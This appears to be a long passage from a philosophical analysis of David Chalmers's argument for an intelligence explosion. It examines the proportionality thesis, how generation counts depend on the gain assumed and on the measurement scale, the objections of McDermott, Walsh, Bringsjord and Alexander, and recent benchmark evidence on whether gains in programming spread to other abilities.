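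Human families show that the substantive claim could be false. Two parents of average ability sometimes have a brilliant daughter. This gives us no reason to expect her child to surpass her by as much as she surpasses her parents, because her intelligence doesn't make her better at producing intelligent children. The claim is more plausible for machines because designing them is intellectual work, but it is still an empirical claim.

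### Forty-nine generations

The induction as Chalmers states it has no time limit. To estimate how long the process would take, we need a size for δ and a target. We can take a gain of 10 per cent every two years from his version of the speed explosion, and a target of a hundred times human intelligence, which he suggests as an example of what AI++ might require.

If AI<sub>0</sub> is at the human level and each generation gains 10 per cent, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> times the human level. That comes to about 97 after 48 generations and 107 after 49, so the hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. Other gains give other counts:

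| Gain per generation | Generations to reach 100 times human | At two years each | At six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 190 years | 48 years |
| 10% | 49 | 98 years | 25 years |
| 20% | 26 | 52 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 12 | 24 years | 6 years |

If each generation improved on the last by 10 per cent and took two years, superintelligence would arrive after about a century, which is hard to reconcile with "within decades". At six months per generation, it would arrive in 25 years. So "soon after" needs a separate premise about speed. Chalmers's premise is that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so he expects each step from AI+ onwards to take much less time than the step from humans to AI+.

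A fourfold speed-up shortens two years to six months only if every part of building a successor speeds up fourfold. Suppose that half of each two-year generation goes to experiments and training runs that take as long as before. Each generation then takes at least a year, however fast the designers think, and 49 generations take at least 49 years.

If each successor were also twice as fast as its creator, as in the full speed explosion, all 49 generations would fit into four years. The last designer would have to run 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 280 trillion, times as fast as the first, which is hard to believe. But most of that speed is unnecessary. If the doubling stopped after ten rounds, at about a thousand times the original speed, the process would take only a month longer.

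Steady percentage growth can also be very slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would need twenty years. He uses a thousandfold rise because some advocates of the singularity expect machines two or three orders of magnitude above the human level.

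### Why δ should be a ratio

Chalmers first defines δ as a difference, which suggests that each generation adds a fixed amount. Suppose humans score 100 on some scale and AI<sub>1</sub> scores 110, so that δ is 10 points. If each generation adds 10 points, reaching 10,000 takes 990 generations, or nearly two thousand years at two years each. By the hundredth generation, 10 points is a gain of less than 1 per cent.

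He therefore suggests treating δ as a ratio of intelligences and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence. This also answers anyone who doubts that repeated gains of δ add up to superintelligence, because repeated multiplication by 1.1, or by any fixed number above 1, eventually passes any multiple. (The number of generations for a hundredfold rise is then the logarithm of 100 to the base δ, rounded up.)

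The ratio reading also changes the comparison with a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human 100. If "as far beyond" refers to a difference, a machine scoring 199 is superintelligent, and gains of 10 per cent per generation reach that score in eight generations. If it refers to a ratio, the machine has to score 10,000. Only the ratio reading gives a gap that deserves the name superintelligence.

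### McDermott and the shrinking series

McDermott claimed in the symposium that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, will reach a limit. The mathematics is correct. In 2010 Chalmers had himself described a case in which a 10 per cent increase leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The overall gain is found by multiplying:

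1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

After four generations the machines are just under 20 per cent more intelligent than AI<sub>0</sub>. After infinitely many they are only about 21 per cent more intelligent, even though every machine has built a more intelligent one.

Chalmers replied in 2012 that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require every machine in the series to surpass its creator by at least δ, a fixed positive amount. In the shrinking example, δ is 10 per cent and the second gain is only 5 per cent. The machine that AI<sub>1</sub> builds is therefore not an AI<sub>2</sub>, and the series stops there. A series that satisfies the definitions cannot converge in this way.

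This reply succeeds against the charge as McDermott worded it. An argument is unsound if a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow. Chalmers's conclusion does follow, so McDermott needed to show that a premise is false, and the possibility of shrinking gains doesn't show that. But the reply gives no reason to believe that the gains will stay the same size. It moves the disagreement to the second premise, as Chalmers recognized. The shrinking series describes what would happen if that premise were false.

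The fixed minimum is also stricter than an explosion requires. If the gain were 10 per cent at first and 9 per cent ever after, the second premise would be false as worded, yet a hundredfold rise would take only 54 generations. The gains need only never fall below some positive minimum, though a low one would slow the rise. At 3 per cent per generation, it would take 156 generations, or about three centuries at two years each.

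Gains that shrink towards zero do not always converge either. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that a system could improve itself infinitely many times and still never double its intelligence, if each improvement is half the size of the last. This is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, in which the first gain is half the starting level. Yampolskiy (2017), a computer scientist who had also contributed to the symposium, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that some shrinking series grow without limit, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

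Yampolskiy's example shows that diminishing gains needn't impose a ceiling, but it does little to support an explosion. If the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains are a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence does eventually reach a hundred times the human level, after roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations. At one generation per second, that would take almost two trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

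### How the scale can make or break the argument

All these percentages assume a scale of intelligence, and Chalmers concedes that the argument's success depends on the scale. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Walsh similarly notes that exponential growth becomes a straight line when we measure it on a logarithmic scale.

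The table below gives scores for the same machines on three scales. On the first, scores start at 100 and rise 10 per cent with each generation. The second is the base-10 logarithm of the first. The third is 1 − 100/x, where x is the score on the first scale, so it starts at 0 and can never reach 1.

| Machine | First scale | Logarithmic scale | Bounded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI<sub>0</sub> | 100 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
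| AI<sub>1</sub> | 110 | 2.041 | 0.091 |
| AI<sub>2</sub> | 121 | 2.083 | 0.174 |
| AI<sub>3</sub> | 133 | 2.124 | 0.249 |
| AI<sub>49</sub> | 10,672 | 4.028 | 0.991 |

On the logarithmic scale, the argument fails if δ is a ratio, because the gains start at 2.07 per cent, fall to 2.03 per cent and keep falling. AI<sub>49</sub> has only about twice the score of AI<sub>0</sub>. On the bounded scale, each gain is smaller than the last by a constant factor, and the scores approach a limit. This is the series McDermott described, although the machines are the same on every scale.

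McDermott's objection therefore depends on the scale as much as Chalmers's argument does. A converging series counts against an explosion only if someone shows that the scale doesn't create the convergence. Test scores often create it, because nobody can answer more than 100 per cent of the questions.

Chalmers restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough that a machine scoring a hundred times the human level would be recognizably superintelligent. This excludes the logarithmic scale, on which a hundred times the human score is 200. That corresponds to a 1 followed by 200 zeros on the first scale, far more than superintelligence requires.

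Our intuitions don't determine a single scale for intelligence, though. Most people would agree that Alan Turing was more intelligent than the average person, but not that he was 1.3 or 4 times as intelligent. Ratios require a scale with a meaningful zero, such as weight, and IQ has no such zero. We could instead measure something with natural units, such as the number of leading researchers needed to do the same work in the same time. "A hundred times" would then have a clear meaning, but it would describe output, which depends on speed and the number of workers as well as on intelligence.

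### A measure on which every creation ranks lower

Although changing the units preserves the order of the machines, measuring something different can reverse it, as Alexander (2020) showed in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*. His measure uses ordinals, which continue the count after all the whole numbers with ω, then ω + 1, and so on.

Alexander lets certain computer programs stand for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0, and a program that prints only a program for 0 stands for 1. In general, a program qualifies if everything it prints is a qualifying program, and it stands for the smallest ordinal above those of all its outputs. A program that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore stands for ω. An AI's score is the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it knows to qualify.

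Now suppose that system X builds system Y alone, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof that X scores higher than Y is short:

1. X can work out from Y's code a program P that prints everything Y would list if someone told it to spend eternity naming the largest qualifying programs it could.
2. Because Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints qualifies, and so that P itself qualifies.
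3. P stands for an ordinal equal to Y's score.
4. X knows that P qualifies, so X's score is higher than Y's.

A sequence of ordinals can't go down forever, so a chain of such lone creators must end. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses the same reasoning to object to the intelligence explosion, since on its assumptions no system can design even one successor more intelligent than itself.

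Alexander doesn't claim that his measure is the only true measure of intelligence, and he notes that the successor may be faster and better at solving practical problems. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, such a chain could look like an explosion even as its ordinal scores fell. The theorem also assumes that systems know every logical consequence of what they know and that the creator is certain of its creation's truthfulness, a certainty no developer has about a language model. It doesn't apply when two systems build a successor together and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other.

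### Narrower versions of the premise

The proportionality thesis is hardest to believe when it covers every possible system and continues to infinity. Chalmers points out that the argument needs much less and suggests three ways to weaken the thesis.

One option is to restrict the thesis to systems of a certain type, which Chalmers labels φ. The argument then needs only that people can build an AI+ of type φ and that each AI<sub>n</sub> of this type can produce an AI<sub>n+1</sub> of the same type. Emulated brains would fail this test if engineers improved them only by copying more accurately. The restriction makes the claim narrower, but nobody has yet identified a type that clearly passes.

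Chalmers also allows a version of the thesis that holds for only one value of δ. This version covers gains that fall and then level off, since we can set δ to the level where they settle.

Finally, the thesis needs to hold only for a limited number of generations, such as 100, if that many gains of δ are enough for superintelligence. Over 100 generations, a gain of just under 5 per cent per generation produces a hundredfold rise. Physical limits are then a problem only if they stop the process within those 100 generations. The gains must still hold up over a long run, and Thorstad objects that evidence from a single point in the history of computing cannot establish that they will.

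### Who is AI<sub>0</sub>?

The first premise is less obvious than it looks. If there is any AI+, there must be a first one, but the induction also needs AI<sub>1</sub> to be more intelligent than its creator, and this doesn't follow from the definition of AI+.

Chalmers calls AI<sub>0</sub> the "(human or artificial) creator" of AI<sub>1</sub>, and in a more formal version he writes, "Let AI<sub>0</sub> be us." Later writers have used the label differently. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions, for example, uses it for the first human-level AI, which would then have to build AI<sub>1</sub> itself for the induction to work. A machine with the abilities of an average person probably couldn't do that.

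"Us" is a better answer, but it can mean each of us or all of us together. A machine counts as AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent individual. Individuals don't build advanced AI systems, though. Thousands of people do, using computers, software and earlier AI systems. This leaves two ways to read AI<sub>0</sub>, and each causes a problem:

- **AI<sub>0</sub> is the most intelligent person.** AI<sub>1</sub> is then more intelligent than AI<sub>0</sub>, but AI<sub>0</sub> did not create it and could not have done so alone. The reasoning that AI<sub>0</sub> can create AI<sub>1</sub> "because it did" fails.
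- **AI<sub>0</sub> is the whole team with its tools.** AI<sub>0</sub> then did create AI<sub>1</sub>, but a machine can be more intelligent than any member of a team without being able to do what the team does. δ may be zero or negative, and the induction never starts.

Good's version has the same weakness, because he compared his machine with "any man however clever". His machine *far* surpasses every individual, which makes it more likely to surpass a team but doesn't guarantee that it will.

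The gap could be large. Suppose 1,000 equally good researchers take two years to build AI<sub>1</sub>, and AI<sub>1</sub> does 10 per cent more work than any one of them. Working alone, it would need about 1,800 years to match their output. If it joined the team, it would raise the team's output by only about 0.1 per cent.

The obvious answer is to copy the machine, since a thousand copies of AI<sub>1</sub> would do 10 per cent more work than the thousand researchers, and the next generation could follow. Chalmers noted that Solomonoff had discussed what we might call a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers. He later argued that speed and population alone might produce something very close to AI++.

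Copying probably saves the induction, but the members of the series are now populations of machines, and δ is the gap between one population and the next. Whether a population can surpass its creators depends on how intelligent each copy is and how many copies its owners can afford to run. A thousand copies of one system may also share the same blind spots, whereas a thousand people have different ideas. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson makes a related distinction, expecting mental capacities to grow "surely in total" but only "probably" for individual creatures and devices.

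Another answer is to start the series later. Where the border between AI+ and lesser systems is vague, Chalmers already lets AI<sub>1</sub> be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. A defender could choose a later starting point in every case, beginning with the first machine that can outdo the entire team that built it, even with the team's tools. The induction then starts safely, but the first premise changes from a truth by definition to a prediction that people who have built a machine more intelligent than any of them will go on to build one more capable than all of them together.

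Walsh raises a version of this worry, arguing that even if people are intelligent enough to design a superhuman AI, that AI may not be good enough to set off an explosion. People would have the AI's help in building the next one, which makes the prediction that AI++ will follow fairly plausible. But until they succeed, progress depends partly on researchers working at human speed, and that time counts towards the decades that "soon after" allows.

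## Restating the argument without a single measure of intelligence

The induction from AI+ to AI++ ranks machines by one number, so it needs a quantity called intelligence that every machine has to some degree. Chalmers assumed such a measure at the start to state the premises, but many researchers and several of his critics doubt that one exists.

### Doubts about the measure

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether a single measure can capture intelligence. As *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) recounts, Charles Spearman explained people's test scores in 1904 by a general factor plus abilities specific to each task, whereas L. L. Thurstone identified seven "primary mental abilities" in 1938. Many researchers still accept a general factor, known as *g*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But Chalmers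 pointed out that even if *g* describes people well, abilities that correlate in humans may not correlate in machines.

Cognitive abilities don't seem to go together in current AI systems, which are far better than people at some things and worse at others. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argue that any way of reducing this to one number is arbitrary. Suppose system A scores 90 at coding and 50 at writing, while system B scores 60 and 70. If both skills count equally, A has the higher average, 70 to 65, but if writing counts three times as much as coding, B does, 67.5 to 60.

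*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that animal intelligence is not a single quantity but points out that humans still vastly outperform chimpanzees. This reply works well for large gaps, because almost any sensible weighting of abilities puts humans ahead, so it helps to make sense of AI++. It helps much less with the induction, which compares each machine with a successor that may be only 10 per cent better overall and worse in some respects.

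Thorstad lists two contributors to the symposium, Chris Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, among those who doubted that the concept of general intelligence makes sense. In his reply, Chalmers answered Nunn's point about culture and discussed the claim in Prinz's *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012) that we probably live in a simulation and will not survive to see AI++. He did not directly address the doubt about general intelligence.

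Chalmers did answer Daniel Dennett, another philosopher in the symposium. According to Chalmers, Dennett objected in *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012) that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. He added that the argument might also work with a less human-centred measure.

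The reply explains why the conclusion would be important, but not why it would be true. A measure built around human concerns might reward charm and general knowledge, which contribute little to designing a better machine. The original argument requires intelligence to be both what enables machines to build better machines and what makes the result matter to us. Chalmers's restatement uses a different capacity for each role.

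Chalmers gave an early version of this idea when he presented the argument in New York in 2009. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who was in the audience, complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. He reported that when people asked about intelligence, Chalmers answered that the argument needed only a quantity G, related by some mathematical function to a set of cognitive capacities, and admitted that the details needed more work. The 2010 paper defines the three terms and states exactly what requirements G must meet. It doesn't establish that any particular capacity meets them, so part of Pigliucci's complaint stands.

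### G and H

G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity people care about that rises with G. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is a specific reasoning ability. He thought it reasonable to expect that we can create systems that program better than we do, that those systems can create even better programmers, and that their reasoning will improve along the way. If so, absent defeaters, both capacities will explode.

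Replacing intelligence with a specific capacity also makes it easier to deal with speed. Marcus Hutter asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether one of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent because it is faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists Walsh's "fast thinking dog" objection, which suggests that it isn't, since a dog would never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thought. But extra speed does improve a chess program's decisions, because more computing power lets it look further ahead. Hutter concluded that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

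To use G, one only has to say what it measures. Speed counts towards G if G is the amount of programming a system can finish in a month, but not if G is the hardest program the system could write given unlimited time. One can then ask whether either capacity amplifies itself without deciding which should be called intelligence.

### The definitions

Chalmers calls any function that assigns a positive number to each cognitive system a parameter. A parameter measures a capacity if the system with the higher number always has more of that capacity. He then defines the following terms:

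- **G′ (G prime)** measures the capacity to create systems with G. G′(*x*) is the highest value of G that a system created by *x* could have. If the best programmer that we can build scores 110, then G′(us) = 110.
- **Strict tracking.** G strictly tracks H if, whenever G(*a*) > G(*b*), H(*a*)/H(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*). A system with 10 per cent more G then has at least 10 per cent more H.
- **Loose tracking.** G loosely tracks H if, for every number *y*, there is a number *x* such that every system with G above *x* has H above *y*. Any level of H, however high, is then guaranteed by enough G.
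- **Self-amplifying.** G is self-amplifying relative to us if G′(us) > G(us) and G strictly tracks G′ in all systems downstream from us, meaning those that we create through a chain of systems with ever higher values of G.

"Create" has to mean something fairly direct here. If it also covered whatever our machines' machines build, G′(us) would already include every later generation, and it might have no highest value.

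### The proof

The argument's two premises are that G is a self-amplifying parameter relative to us and that G loosely tracks H downstream from us. Let AI<sub>0</sub> be us, AI<sub>1</sub> the system with the highest G that we can build, and δ the ratio G(AI<sub>1</sub>)/G(AI<sub>0</sub>).

1. G is self-amplifying relative to us, so we can build a system with more G than we have. Therefore δ is greater than 1.
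2. AI<sub>1</sub> has δ times our G. By strict tracking, it has at least δ times our G′, so G′(AI<sub>1</sub>) ≥ δ × G′(AI<sub>0</sub>).
3. AI<sub>1</sub> is the best system that we can build, so G′(AI<sub>0</sub>) = G(AI<sub>1</sub>). Therefore G′(AI<sub>1</sub>) ≥ δ × G(AI<sub>1</sub>).
4. So AI<sub>1</sub> can build a system AI<sub>2</sub> with at least δ times its own G.
5. The same reasoning applies to AI<sub>2</sub> and to every later system, so G(AI<sub>n</sub>) ≥ δ<sup>*n*</sup> × G(AI<sub>0</sub>). Since δ is greater than 1, this eventually exceeds any number.
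6. By loose tracking, a high enough G guarantees any level of H. So, absent defeaters, H also grows without limit.

Suppose that we score 100 for programming and the best system that we can build scores 110, so that δ is 1.1. The smallest values that the premises allow are then:

| System | Its own G | Best G that it can create (G′) |
|---|---|---|
| AI<sub>0</sub> (us) | 100 | 110 |
| AI<sub>1</sub> | 110 | 121 |
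| AI<sub>2</sub> | 121 | 133.1 |
| AI<sub>3</sub> | 133.1 | 146.4 |

AI<sub>1</sub> has 10 per cent more G than we do, so strict tracking requires its G′ to be at least 121, which is 10 per cent above our 110. If the best system that AI<sub>1</sub> could build scored only 115, its G′ would be less than 5 per cent above ours, and strict tracking would fail.

### What the restatement still assumes

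The proof doesn't mention intelligence, but it keeps the original argument's most important assumption. Strict tracking between G and G′ is the proportionality thesis applied to a different capacity. Like the original argument, the proof also depends on the choice of scale, because a parameter only has to rank systems in the right order.

The advantage is that people can test the assumption without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence. They can give successive AI systems a programming test and see how good a programmer each one can produce.

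In this version, Good's reasoning supports the assumption less directly. Good's machine surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. A system that surpasses us at programming may still be worse at deciding which experiments to run or noticing that a result is wrong, and building a better AI requires those skills too.

Chalmers allowed for this with a weaker condition. G and H can be jointly self-amplifying, so that high values of both together lead to significantly higher values of each. Programming and research judgement might work like this, but a machine would then have to improve at both, and slower improvement in one could hold back the process. As in the original argument, he also allowed the tracking to hold for only one type of system.

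Loose tracking guarantees that enough G will produce any level of H, but it doesn't limit how much G is needed or how long that takes. Chalmers gave an example in which a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 10 per cent per generation, this takes 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if H grew in proportion to G. At two years per generation, that is 146 years instead of 98. With a looser relation, the same increase in H could take thousands of years, so the restated argument needs an additional premise to show that the capacities people care about will explode within decades.

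### A capacity with a ceiling

Some capacities have an upper limit. Hutter's simplest example is a world of only noughts and crosses games. A player who never makes a mistake never loses, and no machine can do better. Whatever G is, it cannot loosely track skill at this game, because no amount of G produces a higher score than perfect play. Changing the scale doesn't help, since all perfect players have the same score.

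Chess is a less clear case. It also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take an impractical amount of computation, so programs can keep getting closer without reaching it. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. These scores approach a limit, but Hutter pointed out that if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − score), they get 10, 100 and 1,000, which grow without limit. G might loosely track chess skill on the new scale but cannot on the original one. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a program that scores 0.999 plays only slightly better than one that scores 0.99.

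Chalmers's informal description of loose tracking is weaker than the formal definition his proof needs. The informal version requires only that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H. Suppose that H = 100 − 100/G. When G is 100, H is 99, and when G is 1,000, H is 99.9. This example fits the informal description because more G always brings a little more H, but it fails the formal definition because H never reaches 100.

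Hutter's general measure of intelligence also has an upper limit. It averages a system's success over all possible environments, giving simpler environments more weight, and its value is always between 0 and 1. The top score belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer can fully implement. Hutter said that, taken at face value, such a limit rules out an intelligence explosion. But he noted that a tiny advantage on this scale might decide which system wins a competition, as a split second can decide a race.

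A ceiling on an ability matters mainly when it is close to the human level. Adults can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so superhuman play is impossible. If the ceiling on scientific ability is far above the best scientists, machines could go well beyond human science before reaching it, and the outcome would look much like an intelligence explosion. Hutter doubted that humans are near the top of his scale but said he could not rule it out.

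### Happiness and wisdom

Chalmers thought an explosion would more plausibly extend to the capacity for science than to the capacity for happiness. Happiness probably doesn't track G, because a brilliant designer of machines is not necessarily happy, and a machine might be excellent at design and feel nothing.

However, the argument can work with H′, the capacity to *create* systems with H, in place of H. A creator doesn't need to have a quality to build something that has it. Deep Blue's programmers built a machine that beat Kasparov, though they could not have beaten him. Chalmers thought it somewhat more plausible that design ability goes along with the capacity to create happy systems than that it goes along with happiness itself. The happiness might appear in the main line of machines, or in offshoots that the designers create alongside that line.

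Using H′ has two drawbacks. First, a designer has to choose to make happy systems, and skill at design doesn't guarantee that it will. Second, the designer has to know what to aim for. This makes wisdom a harder case than chess, because it may take decades to find out whether a decision was wise, and people disagree about which ones were. A machine could be an excellent engineer and still have no reliable way to tell whether its latest creation was wiser than the one before, so even the claim that G tracks H′ is doubtful for wisdom.

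### Correlation obstacles

In what Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle, a capacity amplifies itself but improves few or none of the capacities that people care about. Machines might become ever better at programming, for example, without becoming much better at solving scientific or social problems, fighting wars or making peace, so an explosion in programming might not transform much else.

Computing hardware shows that one quantity can grow enormously without others keeping pace. Thorstad mentions a claim that the intelligence of artificial agents has increased 33 million times in the past fifty years, which amounts to doubling every two years. He asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for this claim to be true and still support the singularity hypothesis. Computing power did grow at roughly this pace for decades, but the machines of 2010 were not millions of times better than those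 of 1960 at conversation or science.

Chalmers considered the extent of correlation an open question. He suspected that enough capacities would correlate with a self-amplifying one to make any explosion interesting, partly because design ability should correlate more strongly with H′ than with H.

### Have gains in programming spread?

The record of AI systems seems at first to support Chalmers. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) show the best score rising from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

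A combined index can rise because of large gains in a few fields. If a system's coding score goes from 50 to 90 while its office-work score stays at 50, the average goes from 50 to 70. A rise from 150 to 167 also doesn't mean that the best system became 11 per cent more capable, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The index can show progress, but not whether one capacity strictly tracks another.

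Results in separate fields are more informative, and they are mixed. AI has improved quickly at both mathematics and programming, but a computer can check answers in both. Gains in persuasion are better evidence that progress is spreading beyond programming, since persuasion has little to do with code. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems outperformed debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But Astra failed many realistic office tasks, and the writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat.

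Even where abilities have risen together, programming may not have caused the others to improve. Developers trained the same models on huge amounts of text on many subjects, so coding and persuasion may have improved for the same reason. If AI systems take over AI development and improve their successors mainly by training them on code, the correlation could weaken. Chalmers raised the same worry about *g*, since a pattern that holds in one population of systems may not hold in the next.

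MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads. The study measured what people produce with AI tools, not the abilities of the AI systems, so it is only indirect evidence about G and H. It shows how a large gain in one part of a job can become a small gain in the result.

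The consequences can be roughly estimated by treating coding activity as G and releases as H. Activity rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, but strict tracking would require releases to reach at least 2.8 times. Loose tracking could still hold. If every further 2.8-fold rise in activity multiplied releases by 1.3, activity would have to grow about 70 million-fold for releases to grow a hundredfold. At 10 per cent growth per generation, that would take 190 generations, or 95 years at six months each. These figures extrapolate wildly from a single result, and better tools for testing and reviewing software could change the ratio. But they show that H can keep rising with G and still miss Chalmers's limit of decades by a wide margin.

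## The proportionality thesis and the case for diminishing returns

Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis, whether or not there is a single measure of intelligence. The thesis is that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. In 2012 Chalmers was inclined to think that the success of his arguments depended largely on this claim, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in the symposium had focused on it.

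In 2010, Chalmers listed several ways the thesis could fail and classed most of them as structural obstacles. People might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. More intelligent systems might be possible but out of reach for human designers, which he called a failure of takeoff. Each gain in intelligence might lead to a smaller one, and more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

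### Room above the human level

Chalmers doubted that human intelligence is close to any limit set by physics or the principles of computation, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach such a limit so recently.

Biology gives Chalmers some support. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons rarely send more than a few hundred signals a second. Engineers don't face these limits, so there is plenty of room for larger and faster minds. It is harder to say how much room there is for better ways of thinking.

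According to Chalmers, McDermott saw little reason to think that AI++ is possible, though he granted that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Humans are probably not far above that minimum, because a species whose intelligence rises slowly will probably start a civilization soon after it becomes able to. Chalmers thought it would be just as surprising if the minimum were close to the maximum, since the space of possible computations is vast and evolution is unlikely to have come near its limits. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

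This leaves open a limit somewhere in between. Suppose the highest possible intelligence is ten times that of the most intelligent human. Humans would be far below the limit, and intelligence could rise by 10 per cent 24 times in a row without reaching it. But if AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, nobody could build it. Chalmers's point about evolution makes a limit just above the human level unlikely, but it does much less to rule out one at ten times that level.

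If human designers can't build anything more intelligent than themselves, the intelligence explosion never starts. Chalmers answered that his arguments for AI and AI+ already suggest we are at a takeoff point for capacities such as programming. A failure of takeoff is therefore much the same as a failure of the extension premise, and the evidence about extendible methods is relevant to both.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Walsh also complained that believers in the singularity often treat the human level as a critical threshold without explaining why it should be special. The human level matters in Chalmers's argument only because people are the first designers in the chain, so he doesn't need it to be special in any other way.

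### Bringsjord's argument from computability

Selmer Bringsjord thought that the theory of computation puts AI++ out of reach. As Chalmers reports the argument, Bringsjord sorts systems by what they can compute in principle. He places Turing machines, the idealized computers that Alan Turing described in 1936, at a level he calls M2. Given enough time and memory, they can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and ordinary computers can compute nothing more. Systems at the next level, M3, could solve problems that no Turing machine can. The best-known is the halting problem of determining, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

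No Turing machine can write a program that solves the halting problem, for a simple reason:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine did write such a program.
2. Writing the program and then running it is itself a step-by-step procedure, so a single Turing machine could do both.
3. That machine would solve the halting problem, and Turing proved that no Turing machine can.

Bringsjord concluded that a series of machines starting with ordinary AI can never reach AI++, so one of Chalmers's premises must be false. He also argued that humans are at M3 and AI can only be at M2, in which case AI could not even match humans.

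Bringsjord's main argument works only if AI++ has to be at M3, and Chalmers's reply is enough to defeat it. Chalmers argued that intelligence, in the ordinary sense, varies enormously within M2. If humans are at that level, then so are mice and apes, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any of them, even Einstein, is near the top. Computers vary just as widely. Mac Hack and Deep Blue could both, in principle, have run on the same Turing machine, but good amateurs could beat Mac Hack, while Deep Blue beat the world champion.

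Chalmers added that the theory rules out creation only when a machine uses nothing but its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If M3 processes exist in nature, an AI at M2 might find them and send out instructions for building a device that uses them.

Chalmers saw little reason to accept Bringsjord's other claim, that humans are at M3. Bringsjord had defended it elsewhere with arguments from Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers thinks those arguments fail. If humans are at M3, some natural process must make this possible, and engineers could presumably use the same process in a machine. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* assumes instead that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature. If he is right, nothing in the universe is at M3, and an AI's inability to reach it would not be a disadvantage.

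### Speed as a fallback

Chalmers argued that even if returns diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would still produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his reply to McDermott, he gave the example of a being that does the Manhattan Project's work in one second. Since McDermott allowed that AI+ is possible, Chalmers could replace the project's hundreds of geniuses with hundreds of AI+ systems, which makes the gap between such a being and us even wider.

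Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of the same size and ability would have to work 158 million times as fast as people do to finish five years of thinking in one second. Even at a thousand times human speed, it would finish in less than two days.

But most of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and faster thought would not have built them in a second. The fallback is therefore most convincing for work that needs little except thought, such as mathematics and much of software design. It also doesn't establish the original conclusion. Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so he claimed only that such a system would be "very close to AI++".

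### Turing and hill-leaping

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he found the proportionality thesis somewhat plausible. He expected a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next generation might gain much more than 10 per cent. His evidence was that the relatively small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person had made a large difference to what they designed.

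He also considered the possibility that designers get stuck. If they improve a system only by small steps, each better than the last, they could end up like a climber who always walks uphill and reaches the top of a foothill instead of the mountain. Chalmers thought this unlikely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a climber is stuck only when every direction leads down. If there were 20 independent directions, each with an even chance of going up, the chance that all of them went down would be about one in a million. In real systems the directions aren't independent, so the true chance is higher, but designers who can change thousands of things still have many ways to avoid getting stuck.

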